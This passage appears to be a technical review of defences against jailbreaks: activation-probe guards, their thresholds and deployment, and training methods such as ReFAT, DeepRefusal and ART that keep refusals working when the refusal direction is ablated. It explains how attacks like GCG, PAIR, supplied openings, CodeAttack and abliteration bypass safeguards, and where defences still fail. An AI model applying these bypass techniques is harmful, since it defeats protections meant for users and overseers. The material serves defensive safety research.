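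AUROC, the most common summary of a classifier's performance, hides this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no host would use. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* gives an example from a related task, recognising conversations in which a lot is at stake. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, but they caught only about 43% of the high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A prompted Llama-70B, which used far more compute, caught about 55%.

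Small test sets can't establish a low false-alarm rate. A guard that flags none of 100 harmless prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of about 3%. The requests used to set the threshold should be separate from the reference prompts and the final test set, and preferably come from a different source than the test set.

When some mistakes matter more than others, the developer can give them different weights. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counted as much as ten extra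 points of missed attacks. These weights suit a service where attacks are very rare, and a host that is more worried about each missed attack would choose different weights.

### Which tokens and which layers to read

The last instruction token is the natural place to read harmfulness, because the template tokens after it reflect refusal more strongly. This matters most for jailbreaks that suppress refusal, since the signal at the final template token may then resemble that of an ordinary answered request. Testing only plain requests won't reveal that a guard reads the wrong token. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trained a probe at the last token of the whole prompt and got an AUROC of at least 0.99 on four small models. But three of the four models refused nearly all the harmful prompts, so a probe that read refusal could have scored about as well.

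A guard that reads only one token relies on attention to carry everything relevant to that position. Zhao and colleagues tested this on short requests, but prompts can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, with a harmful request somewhere in the middle. A guard can instead score every token and combine the results. Kramár and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using probes they trained only on shorter prompts.

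| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | False alarms on harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Highest weighted average over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |

Averaging scores over the whole prompt dilutes a short harmful passage so much that the probe misses it. Taking the highest score avoids this, but a long harmless prompt is then more likely to produce a high score by chance. The last method in the table also weights the tokens in each 10-token window by learned importance, and it kept both kinds of error fairly low. Training directly on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

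A guard that reads only the request also can't use evidence from the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that some attacks scatter a harmful request through harmless text, and that such attacks often become recognisable only once the model starts to answer. Anthropic's guard therefore keeps scoring tokens during the answer.

Zhao and colleagues give each layer equal weight, which is simple but lets uninformative layers dilute the score. They found that harmfulness had its strongest effects in the middle layers, and a developer could average only the layers that work best on held-out prompts. Alternatively, a trained probe can learn the weights. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe using all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of a set of recorded jailbreaks, and probes using fewer layers consistently did worse. Kramár and colleagues used only one middle layer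 and still got results comparable to those of prompted language models, so using every layer isn't essential.

### Centres or a trained probe

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the usual baseline as a linear probe whose weights come from logistic regression on one layer's activations. The centre method fits no weights, so it works with few examples, but an activation entry that varies a lot for irrelevant reasons can affect the cosine similarity as much as one that tracks harm.

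A trained probe can learn to ignore such entries, but it can also learn accidental features of its training data. Kwon's probe, whose harmful training examples came from AdvBench, gave AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.97 out of 1 but gave differently worded unsafe prompts from XSTest only 0.49. Retraining on harmful prompts from several sources improved detection but raised the false-alarm rate on XSTest's harmless prompts from 12% to 64%. Adding varied harmful prompts without matching harmless ones may therefore only replace missed harmful prompts with false alarms.

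Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, dealt with one such accident by placing both harmful and harmless training prompts inside jailbreak templates. The template then no longer predicts the label, so the probe has to rely on the request. The same precaution would make sense for the centre method, which may otherwise classify any role-play as harmful or, as perhaps happened on Qwen2, as harmless.

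Harmless examples are usually much easier to collect than harmful ones. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) found that when positive examples were scarce, adding many negative ones worked better on average than keeping the two groups equal. Their tasks were detecting spam and dishonesty, so the result may not carry over to harmful requests, but it is easy to test. Bosco and Srinivasan instead mapped a harmfulness direction from Llama-3.1-8B into Falcon-Mamba-7B, which carries information along the text in a recurrent state rather than using attention. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the mapped direction caught 11.4 percentage points more harmful prompts than one computed from the few labels available for Falcon-Mamba.

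Probes that read the answer as well need a different training method, because the label applies to the whole exchange while the probe scores every token as it appears. If two exchanges begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening, although the opening is harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* averages the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger the guard. Training also gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful, so the probe can still give the opening a low score. Probes without both changes let more jailbreaks through.

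A probe's design can affect its error more than the random starting point used in training. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points. Using validation data to choose the best start reduced the weighted error by 0.003 in the median case. Switching from a simple averaged probe to the best design reduced it by 0.039, from 0.064 to 0.025.

### One signal or one per risk category

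Because harmfulness directions differ between risk categories, a single harmful centre may represent some of them poorly. Zhao and colleagues saw this problem on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where the Qwen2 guard caught 21.5% of sexual content and 39.5% of hate with the original 200 reference prompts. After they added a small number of harmful examples from the dataset to the harmful centre (they mention 50 from the sexual category), these rates rose to 94.1% and 91.9%. The Llama-3 guard improved by similar amounts.

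Some of this gain probably comes from matching the dataset's style. Many of its entries are opinions or insults rather than instructions, so they differ from the reference prompts in form as well as topic. The figures include only detection rates, but moving the harmful centre towards this kind of text may also make the guard flag similar harmless text.

The Llama-2 guard caught about 80% or more of nearly every category without extra examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because Llama-2's harmfulness directions are more alike across categories, which would let one centre cover more of them. Another possible cause, suggested by the guard's results on ToxicChat, is that a threshold of zero is too low for Llama-2 on this kind of text.

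A developer who needs broad coverage could compute a separate harmful centre for each category and use the highest score. This avoids averaging activations that point in different directions, and the host can see which category scored highest. However, each category adds its own false alarms. Ten categories with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% each could together flag up to 1% of harmless requests, so the developer should set the threshold on the combined score. Anthropic and Google have published work on narrower guards, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for cyberattacks.

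### Conversations with several turns

An attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look acceptable alone. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied what happens to the harmfulness signal in such conversations. They used three automated attack methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and compared the harmful conversations with harmless ones on matching topics.

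Separability, measured by AUROC, grew as the conversation went on. The increase was clearest for two of the three attack methods, and the signal was strongest in the middle and late layers. These attacks therefore don't seem to work by preventing the model from detecting harm. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that the later messages may simply be more explicit, which would also make them easier to detect.

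The guard needs the whole conversation to benefit from this. Separability was highest when the model received the full history in its normal chat format. It generally fell when the model received only the latest message or the full conversation packed into a single message. A host should therefore read the signal at the end of each user message in the live conversation.

The reference prompts need to include conversations too. Directions from single requests were less reliable than directions from the final turns of conversations, especially in early layers. Even the conversation directions worked best on the attack method they came from, and directions from different methods had low to moderate cosine similarity, so a guard built from one style of gradual escalation may do worse on another. Husieva and Alvarez didn't build a guard, so their results don't include a detection rate at a fixed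 false-alarm rate.

Kramár and colleagues' results show how hard it is to catch multi-turn attacks without flagging harmless conversations. The probe they selected missed 26.3% of the attacks and flagged 11.5% of harmless conversations about security, even though it had been trained on conversations as well as single prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed only 13.5% of the attacks but flagged 19.7% of the harmless conversations.

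Checking every turn also raises the chance of a false alarm in each conversation. If the mistakes are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per turn becomes nearly 2% over 20 turns, so the developer should measure false alarms per conversation. If the signal becomes clear only late in an attack, the model may already have given part of the harmful answer by the time the guard fires.

### Blocking, or steering towards refusal

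When the guard fires, the simplest response is to block the request and return a fixed refusal. Another is to steer the model by adding a direction to its activations so that it generates its own refusal. Kwon's results show why steering works badly when the harmfulness direction is added to every request, rather than only when the guard fires.

Kwon tested the direction for both detection and steering on Qwen2.5-1.5B, under an attack that supplies the opening words of the model's answer. The probe flagged 100% of the harmful prompts, none of the ordinary harmless ones, and 12% of the harmless but alarming prompts in XSTest. Because the attack comes after the prompt, it cannot change the activations that the probe reads. The detection figures therefore measure ordinary classification and don't extend to attacks that rewrite the prompt. When Kwon used the direction for steering, the best setting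 restored refusal on 83% of the harmful requests but also made the model refuse 40% of the harmless ones.

Steering at every token also changes how the model represents harmless prompts, so they start to look harmful. Kwon reduced the damage by steering only the answer tokens. At the same direction and strength, this restored refusal on 48% of harmful requests and caused refusal of 12% of harmless ones, compared with 58% and 40% when steering every token. Stronger steering restored more refusals but raised over-refusal to 28%, and at even higher strength the model stopped writing coherent text.

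Gated steering steers the model only on requests that the detector flags. In the version by Bosco and Srinivasan, a probe scores each prompt once, and if the score exceeds the threshold, the system adds a refusal direction throughout the answer. The probe doesn't rescore at every token because text written after a flagged prompt also tends to score as harmful, so the gate would keep triggering on that text.

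The direction used for steering has to be different from the one used for detection. The probe's weights separated harmful from harmless prompts well but did not control refusal when Bosco and Srinivasan amplified them, so they steered with a difference in means. They had to compute this difference from a layer's output before the layer adds it to the residual stream, because directions from the stream itself made the two transformers they tested produce degenerate text. This result is hard to reconcile with that of Arditi and colleagues, who steered successfully with residual-stream directions, although they did so on plain harmless instructions and not jailbreaks.

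Gated steering lowered the success rate of one type of jailbreak on Falcon-Mamba from 98% to 5% and reduced jailbreaks in three other kinds of architecture. But Bosco and Srinivasan found that returning a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fired worked just as well. Both systems act only when the detector fires, so they miss the same harmful requests and interfere with the same harmless ones. Steering might still be worth using for a refusal that addresses the particular request, but it adds a strength setting that can go wrong, so the fixed refusal should be the default. Either guard can fail against attackers who optimise their prompts against it.

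### Activation probes in deployed safeguards

A host's third option is to pass a flagged request to a slower, more accurate classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to escalating a request to a manager. Because a first-stage flag doesn't by itself lead to a refusal, the first stage can have a fairly high false-alarm rate, and a probe that uses little compute is accurate enough for it.

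Probing the protected model's own activations takes far less computation than running a separate classifier. An earlier Anthropic guard, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used separate language models to check requests and answers, which added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the protected model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

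Anthropic tested a two-stage guard in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The guard scored live traffic, but its verdicts didn't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system combined the two scores with roughly equal weight and would have refused 0.05% of all traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares this system with three earlier designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons of mass destruction.

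| Guard | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The probe cut compute about eightfold compared with the earlier two-stage design, which is a strong argument for using it. The evidence that it improves robustness is weaker. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 on the one before it, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. The final system also refused slightly more ordinary traffic than the two designs before it.

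The probe saves money, and it also tends to make different mistakes from an external classifier. On recorded jailbreaks, its scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores caught more jailbreaks than either did alone. But the probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did, which is a reason not to let it refuse requests by itself.

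Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly found that their best probes had error rates comparable to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The selected probe and Flash both missed 8.6% of short attacks, but the probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, compared with 0.3% for Flash. A 0.7% false-alarm rate would be high for a system that blocks requests outright.

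Kramár and colleagues then used the probe alone for the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to Flash. This combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges were wide and mostly overlapped. The work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini to detect cyber misuse.

OpenAI also uses this kind of guard. According to its *Path to Astra*, it added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6 and built further safeguards on top of them for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards, taken together, may flag legitimate work as misuse and then slow, pause or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. A false alarm in a chat blocks one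 answer, but in a long-running task it can interrupt hours of work, so a host that guards such tasks needs to measure false alarms per task as well as per request.

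## Training a model to refuse while its refusal direction is removed

A guard protects a model only while someone runs the guard. Once a developer releases the weights, the model has to keep refusing on its own. The developer can prepare for this by removing the refusal direction during training and training the model to refuse anyway.

Removing a model's refusal direction while training it to refuse is a form of adversarial training, which means attacking a model during training so that it learns to behave well under attack. Adversarial training of language models usually takes a lot of compute, because finding one effective prompt attack can require thousands of runs of the model. Removing a known direction requires only a subtraction at each layer. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReFAT, a method that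 uses this removal as its attack.

### The ReFAT procedure

ReFAT fine-tunes a chat model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The training loop works as follows:

1. Every four steps, run the current model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. At each layer, subtract the average harmless activation at the last prompt token from the average harmful one.
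2. At each step, take a batch of harmful examples and a batch of harmless ones.
3. With probability 0.5, subtract the differences from step 1 from the activations of the harmful requests.
4. Measure how likely the model is to give the refusals.
5. Measure how likely it is to give the helpful answers to the harmless requests, always without the subtraction.
6. Update the weights to make both more likely.

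The model's activations change during training, so a refusal direction computed at the start would soon be out of date. Recomputing it every four steps keeps the subtraction removing the direction that currently separates harmful from harmless requests.

In symbols, the loss is

L = L_refuse + L_help

L_refuse = −p · E[log P(y | x, H − R)] − (1 − p) · E[log P(y | x, H)]

L_help = −E[log P(y | x, H)]

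Here x is a request, y is the answer the model should give, H is the request's activations, R is the set of differences (one per layer), and p is the probability of subtracting them. E is an average over harmful examples in L_refuse and harmless examples in L_help.

Suppose the model gives a refusal a probability of 0.8 normally but 0.1 after the subtraction. With p = 0.5, L_refuse is −0.5 ln 0.1 − 0.5 ln 0.8, or about 1.26. The first term contributes 1.15 of this, so training mainly raises the probability of refusal after the subtraction. The second term keeps ordinary refusals from getting worse.

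Yu and colleagues tried p at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and found that 0.5 gave the best balance between plain and rewritten harmful requests. Training was most stable when they removed the differences from the last half or three-quarters of the layers. They trained on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, plus 150 harmless ones from XSTest that sound alarming, to limit over-refusal. One pass over the data was enough, and further passes tended to raise the attack success rate. The finished model runs without the subtraction.

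### Refusing from what remains

To see what the model can learn, suppose its activations have two entries. Requests about fraud have the activation (5, 3), requests about weapons have (5, −3), and harmless requests have (1, 0). The two harmful kinds average (5, 0), so the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests is (4, 0). At first the model refuses whenever the first entry is above 3.

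Subtracting (4, 0) moves the harmful requests to (1, 3) and (1, −3). The first entry is now the same as for a harmless request, so the model answers, and the loss is high. Training can reduce this loss by making the model also refuse when the second entry is far from zero. The model can't refuse everything, because refusing the harmless examples at (1, 0) would raise L_help.

The second entry survives because its values for fraud and weapons cancel in the average. Subtracting the difference in means makes the averages for harmful and harmless requests equal in every entry at that layer and token, so the model needs information that the averages don't capture in order to refuse. It might use differences between kinds of harm, as here, or signals at other tokens. If training later adds a signal that is similar for all harmful requests, the averages will differ again, and recomputing the subtraction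 will remove that signal too.

Subtracting the difference is not the same as directional ablation, a projection that removes everything an activation has along the direction, however much that is. In the test attack, Yu and colleagues also put back the average harmless amount:

h' = h − r(r·h) + c·r

Here r is the refusal direction, scaled to unit length, and c is the average of r·h over harmless requests. The last term was added because c is not near zero on Llama-3-8B, and setting the component along r to zero noticeably damaged the model.

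| Activation | After subtraction (training) | After projection | After projection with the harmless average restored (testing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud request, (5, 3) | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 3) |
| More extreme request, (7, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 3) |

Subtraction and the test attack give the same result for a typical request. When a request is more extreme, subtraction leaves part of the old signal, so the model can still partly rely on that signal during training but not in the test.

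The two operations also differ when repeated. Projecting out the same direction again at the next layer changes nothing if that layer has added nothing along it. Subtractions accumulate in the residual stream, so subtracting similar differences at successive layers could move the fraud request from (1, 3) to (−3, 3), well outside the harmless range. Since training applies the subtraction only to harmful requests, a model might learn to recognise these unusual activations instead of the harm in the request. Yu and colleagues don't report a test for this. A developer could test for it by applying the subtraction to harmless requests after training and checking whether the model refuses them.

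### Do prompt attacks work like ablation?

ReFAT is meant to protect against prompt attacks as well as ablation because, according to Yu and colleagues, successful prompt attacks have much the same effect inside the model as removing the refusal direction. They studied four attacks on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. GCG appends an optimised string to the request, PAIR has a second language model rewrite it repeatedly, and AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve new wordings. The fourth inserts the request into human-written templates.

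For each attack, they took the requests that succeeded and averaged the change in activations from the original wording to the attacked wording. In all but the earliest layers, this average change was much closer to the opposite of the refusal direction than chance would explain. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found a similar effect with six attacks, which reduced activation along the refusal direction by up to 83%.

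These measurements show that the signal falls when an attack succeeds, but not that the fall causes the success. To test this, Yu and colleagues restored the signal in the attacked requests, using the formula above with c set to the average for the original harmful requests. If an attack had moved a fraud request from (5, 3) to (1, 3), this would move it back to (5, 3). All four attacks then succeeded far less often.

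This is good evidence that the attacks need a low refusal signal to work. It is weaker evidence that they work only by lowering the signal. Raising it can make a model refuse harmless requests too, so restoring it might stop an attack that works in some other way. Yu and colleagues partly addressed this by checking general ability after restoration. Llama-3-8B scored 7.07 on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, compared with 7.24 before, and a model that refused everything would be unlikely to score that high. But this result is also in some tension with Arditi and colleagues' finding that adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests.

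Yu and colleagues also compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors and found that the directions from the last few layers came close to the worst disturbance in the set. This test is less persuasive because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to any signal the model uses, so a meaningful direction should easily disturb the model more than they do. An optimised disturbance could be much worse.

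Zhao and colleagues point out in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the last prompt token mainly reflects refusal, so an attacked request may resemble a harmless one there because the model accepts both. They therefore dispute Yu and colleagues' interpretation of the direction as a measure of harmfulness, in which the signal falls because the model represents the attacked request as less harmful. The harmfulness signal itself often stayed high under attack, though less reliably when the attack used persuasion.

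ReFAT could work under either interpretation, but the two differ on where to expect failures. If the harmfulness signal survives most attacks, training without the refusal direction encourages the model to base its refusals on that signal instead. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the two signals separately, so it's unclear whether this happens. An attack that also lowers the harmfulness signal weakens something a ReFAT model may rely on, so developers should test persuasion separately.

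### ReFAT's results

Yu and colleagues tested each model on 400 harmful requests and averaged the verdicts of three judge models. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. R2D2 trains against GCG strings, CAT against perturbations of the input embeddings, and LAT against perturbations of the hidden activations.

| Training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
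| Ordinary refusal training | 4.9% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% |
| R2D2 | 4.8% | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| CAT | 7.4% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% |
| LAT | 3.3% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | 7.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |

ReFAT defended against ablation far better than the other methods tested. After ablation, a ReFAT model gave harmful answers as often as the original model did without any attack. Ordinary refusal training on the same requests barely helped, so the gain came from removing the refusal direction during training, not from the extra refusal data.

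ReFAT also had the lowest rate under PAIR, but LAT and CAT did better against GCG. If GCG worked only by removing the refusal direction, the method that best resists removal should probably have done best against it too. The comparison with LAT isn't entirely fair, though, because Yu and colleagues used a LAT model that others had released instead of training one on the same data. ReFAT was also worse than ordinary refusal training on plain harmful requests.

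On the other two models, ReFAT reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded under ablation from 85.6% to 21.1% (Mistral-7B) and from 92.8% to 18.8% (Gemma-7B). The best alternatives reduced it to about 44%.

The side effects were small. Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from 65.9 to 65.2 and its MT-Bench score from 7.24 to 6.98. It answered 97.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 97.2%. Of 5,700 MMLU questions, Llama-3-8B refused none, Mistral two and Gemma six.

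With its refusal direction removed, the trained Llama often began in a friendly, willing tone and then declined. When asked how to steal someone's identity, for example, it opened with a joke and then refused. The attack therefore still affected the opening words but no longer determined the rest of the answer.

Some optimised strings still bypassed the defence by making the model respond in an unusual language or style. In one example, the model apologised in Italian and then supplied the harmful code. In another, it explained a software exploit in slangy English. Yu and colleagues suggest that the requests used to compute the refusal direction covered too narrow a range of language, and they recommend a more varied set. They don't give a failure rate by language.

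### Checking the cost claim

Yu and colleagues say that R2D2 needs about 1,700 times as many total passes through the model as ReFAT. A forward pass computes the model's output, and a backward pass computes gradients. They report the following counts per training step.

| Training | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 1 | 1 |
| ReFAT | 1.5 | 1 |
| CAT and LAT | 11 | 11 |
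| R2D2 | 2,566 | 6 |

The extra half pass for ReFAT is consistent with its settings on Llama-3-8B, where running 64 requests every four steps averages 16 per step, or half a batch of 32.

The figure of 1,700 holds only for forward passes, since 2,566 / 1.5 is about 1,710. Counting all passes gives 2,572 / 2.5, or about 1,030. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, and weighting the passes accordingly lowers the ratio to about 740. The accompanying claim that ReFAT needs 10 times less computation than CAT and LAT is more accurate, since the ratio for all passes is 8.8.

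The correction doesn't affect the practical choice. ReFAT needs only 25% more passes than ordinary refusal training, so a developer with enough compute to fine-tune a model can also use ReFAT.

### DeepRefusal: one fixed direction, removed at random

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried recomputing the refusal direction during training and found this unstable. A refusal direction should cause refusal when added and prevent it when removed, but the recomputed vector often failed to do so. Their method, DeepRefusal, therefore selects one direction that passes both tests before training starts and keeps it fixed.

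DeepRefusal projects this direction out at random places. For each layer, a random draw with probability p decides whether to intervene there at all. If so, a further draw with the same probability decides for each token:

h' = h − Q·M·r(r·h)

Q is 1 or 0 for the layer, and M is 1 or 0 for the token. With p = 0.5, the method removes the direction at any given layer and token a quarter of the time. It draws separately for the residual stream and for the outputs of the layer's two components. The model may lose its refusal signal at one layer and have to produce it again at a later one. DeepRefusal's published loss also applies the removal to harmless examples, which ReFAT does not do, so the model can't use the removal as a cue to refuse.

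Safety training tends to affect the first few words of an answer most, and an attacker can exploit this by supplying a compliant opening for the model to continue. DeepRefusal therefore also trains the model to refuse after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. Xie and colleagues measured how much each of the two parts of the training contributed on Llama-3-8B.

| Training | GCG | Supplied opening | Ablation |
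|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 62.0% | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| With harmful openings only | 50.0% | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| With ablation only | 50.0% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepRefusal (both) | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Each part of the training protected against the attack it imitated and did almost nothing against the other. GCG's success rate fell to a low level only when both parts were used. GCG still succeeded half the time against a model that resisted ablation completely, which is difficult to explain if GCG works mainly by removing the refusal direction. The direction may be one of several things that an optimised string changes, and the opening words of the answer seem to be another. A developer who wants protection against adversarial prompts should therefore not rely on ablation training alone.

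The removal probability had a sharp effect on the same model. Xie and colleagues measured over-refusal on 200 harmless but alarming prompts.

| p | Ablation success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Almost all of the protection appeared between 0.3 and 0.5, and higher values mainly increased over-refusal. At 0.5, the chance that a training example loses the direction at all 32 layers is less than one in a billion. The model therefore withstood full ablation even though this practically never occurred in training. The threshold may differ between models, so developers should repeat the search instead of copying the value.

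Xie and colleagues tested two versions of ablation. The attacker either computes the refusal direction on the original model and applies it to the defended one, or computes a new direction on the defended model. Each cell gives the attack success rate before and after DeepRefusal.

| Model | Ablation, original direction | Ablation, new direction | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.5% → 0.4% | 92.5% → 0.2% | 87.1% → 0.2% |
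| Llama-2-7B | 90.4% → 0.0% | 90.4% → 36.9% | 49.0% → 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.8% → 0.0% | not reported | 86.5% → 73.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.9% → 1.3% | 78.9% → 0.0% | 89.6% → 0.0% |

The second version matters because Llama-2 looked fully protected until the attacker recomputed the direction, after which more than a third of the requests succeeded. Brugere and colleagues object more generally that ReFAT, DeepRefusal and the later method ART leave harmful and harmless activations separable, so an attacker can always estimate another direction from different prompts, layers or tokens.

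Llama-3-8B held up better. Xie and colleagues tried three other ways of constructing the refusal direction, including the perpendicular and independent directions of Wollschläger and colleagues, and no attack succeeded on more than 1.3% of requests. But each test removed directions constructed in only one way, and other models may behave more like Llama-2. Coalson and Hong criticise ReFAT and DeepRefusal for training against the loss of only one direction at a time. Their own method removes every direction found so far before training the model to refuse again.

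DeepRefusal's other weak point was CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks and still succeeded on 73.5% of them on Mistral. For harmful instructions translated into Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam, the success rate fell below 1% on Llama-3 and to between 3% and 6% on Mistral. These tests didn't include strings optimised to change the model's language, so they don't show whether DeepRefusal would stop the failures seen with ReFAT.

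After DeepRefusal training, Llama-3-8B kept its MMLU score, but its GSM8K score fell from 75.4 to 72.4 and its MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 5.94. Xie and colleagues say that over-refusal did not rise significantly, but they compare DeepRefusal only with other defences, not with the original models, so their comparison can't show how much over-refusal the training added. Llama-3 refused 29.0% of the test prompts after DeepRefusal training, compared with 39.5% after ordinary refusal training.

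It remains unclear whether a fixed direction is better than a moving one. When Xie and colleagues switched DeepRefusal to a direction recomputed during training, as in ReFAT, ablation succeeded on 75.8% of requests, whereas Yu and colleagues had reported 10.4% for ReFAT on the same model. The switched version wasn't a full copy of ReFAT, and the two groups' ablation attacks also differed in strength. The undefended Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 92.5% of requests in Xie's study and 53.3% in Yu's. ReFAT's low figure may therefore partly reflect a weaker attack, different requests or stricter judges. Brugere and colleagues have since compared ReFAT and ART under identical attacks.

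### ART: simulating the weight edit

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) starts from defences against fine-tuning, including TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. Neither prepares a model for abliteration, the removal of its refusal direction. Abliterating a SEAM-protected Llama-3.1-8B raised the attack success rate on BeaverTails, a set of harmful prompts, from 2% to 73%.

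Their response was abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. ReFAT and DeepRefusal alter activations during training, but ART edits the weights, as an attacker would. It has an inner loop that finds the most damaging edit and an outer loop that trains against it:

1. Compute a difference in means at each layer between harmful and acceptable examples.
2. For each layer separately, edit its weights to remove that direction and measure how much more likely the harmful answers become.
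3. Keep the edit that makes them most likely.
4. Change the original weights so that harmful answers become less likely in the edited model and acceptable answers stay likely in the unedited one.

To save computation, ART chooses the worst layer only once every 10 steps. It also computes the gradient at the edited weights and applies it to the original weights, which avoids differentiating through the edit.

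The loss on the edited model is −log(C + ε), where C is the cross-entropy of the harmful answers and ε is a small constant. Cross-entropy is high when the model gives an answer low probability, so reducing this loss makes harmful answers less likely. Because of the logarithm, the slope of the loss with respect to C shrinks as C grows. The slope is about −1/C, so its size is 2 when C is 0.5 and 0.25 when C is 4. Without the logarithm, the slope would stay constant, and training could go on damaging the model after the harmful answers had become very unlikely.

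ReFAT and DeepRefusal train the model to refuse after its refusal direction is removed. ART only trains it to make the harmful answer unlikely after the removal, without specifying what it should write instead. A low attack success rate could therefore include nonsense as well as refusals. Kuo and colleagues don't report how coherent the ART models were after the removal.

They tested ART only on BeaverTails, either alone or on top of another defence. The table shows the success rate of abliteration.

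| Model | Other defence | Without ART | With ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | None | 93% | 49% |
| Gemma-3-1B | SEAM | 80% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-1B | TAR | 76% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 99% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SEAM | 98% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TAR | 83% | 67% |

ART lowered abliteration's success rate in every case, by 16 to 44 percentage points, but abliteration still succeeded about half the time or more. The two models' figures aren't directly comparable, because Kuo and colleagues used different judges and trained Llama for 1,000 steps but Gemma for 200. When the attacker also supplied a compliant opening for Gemma's response, the attack succeeded 56% to 68% of the time with ART. *Fool's Gold* (2026) summarises ART's remaining weakness as an escape rate of 0.49 to 0.68, which matches the Gemma results but leaves out the 78% on Llama with SEAM.

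These rates look much worse than those for ReFAT and DeepRefusal, partly because the attack was harder to resist. On Gemma, Kuo and colleagues tried edits at every layer and at several strengths, and counted the attack on a request as successful if any edit worked. When they tested the SEAM-protected Llama on AdvBench, one randomly chosen edit succeeded on 4% of requests and the full search succeeded on 96%.

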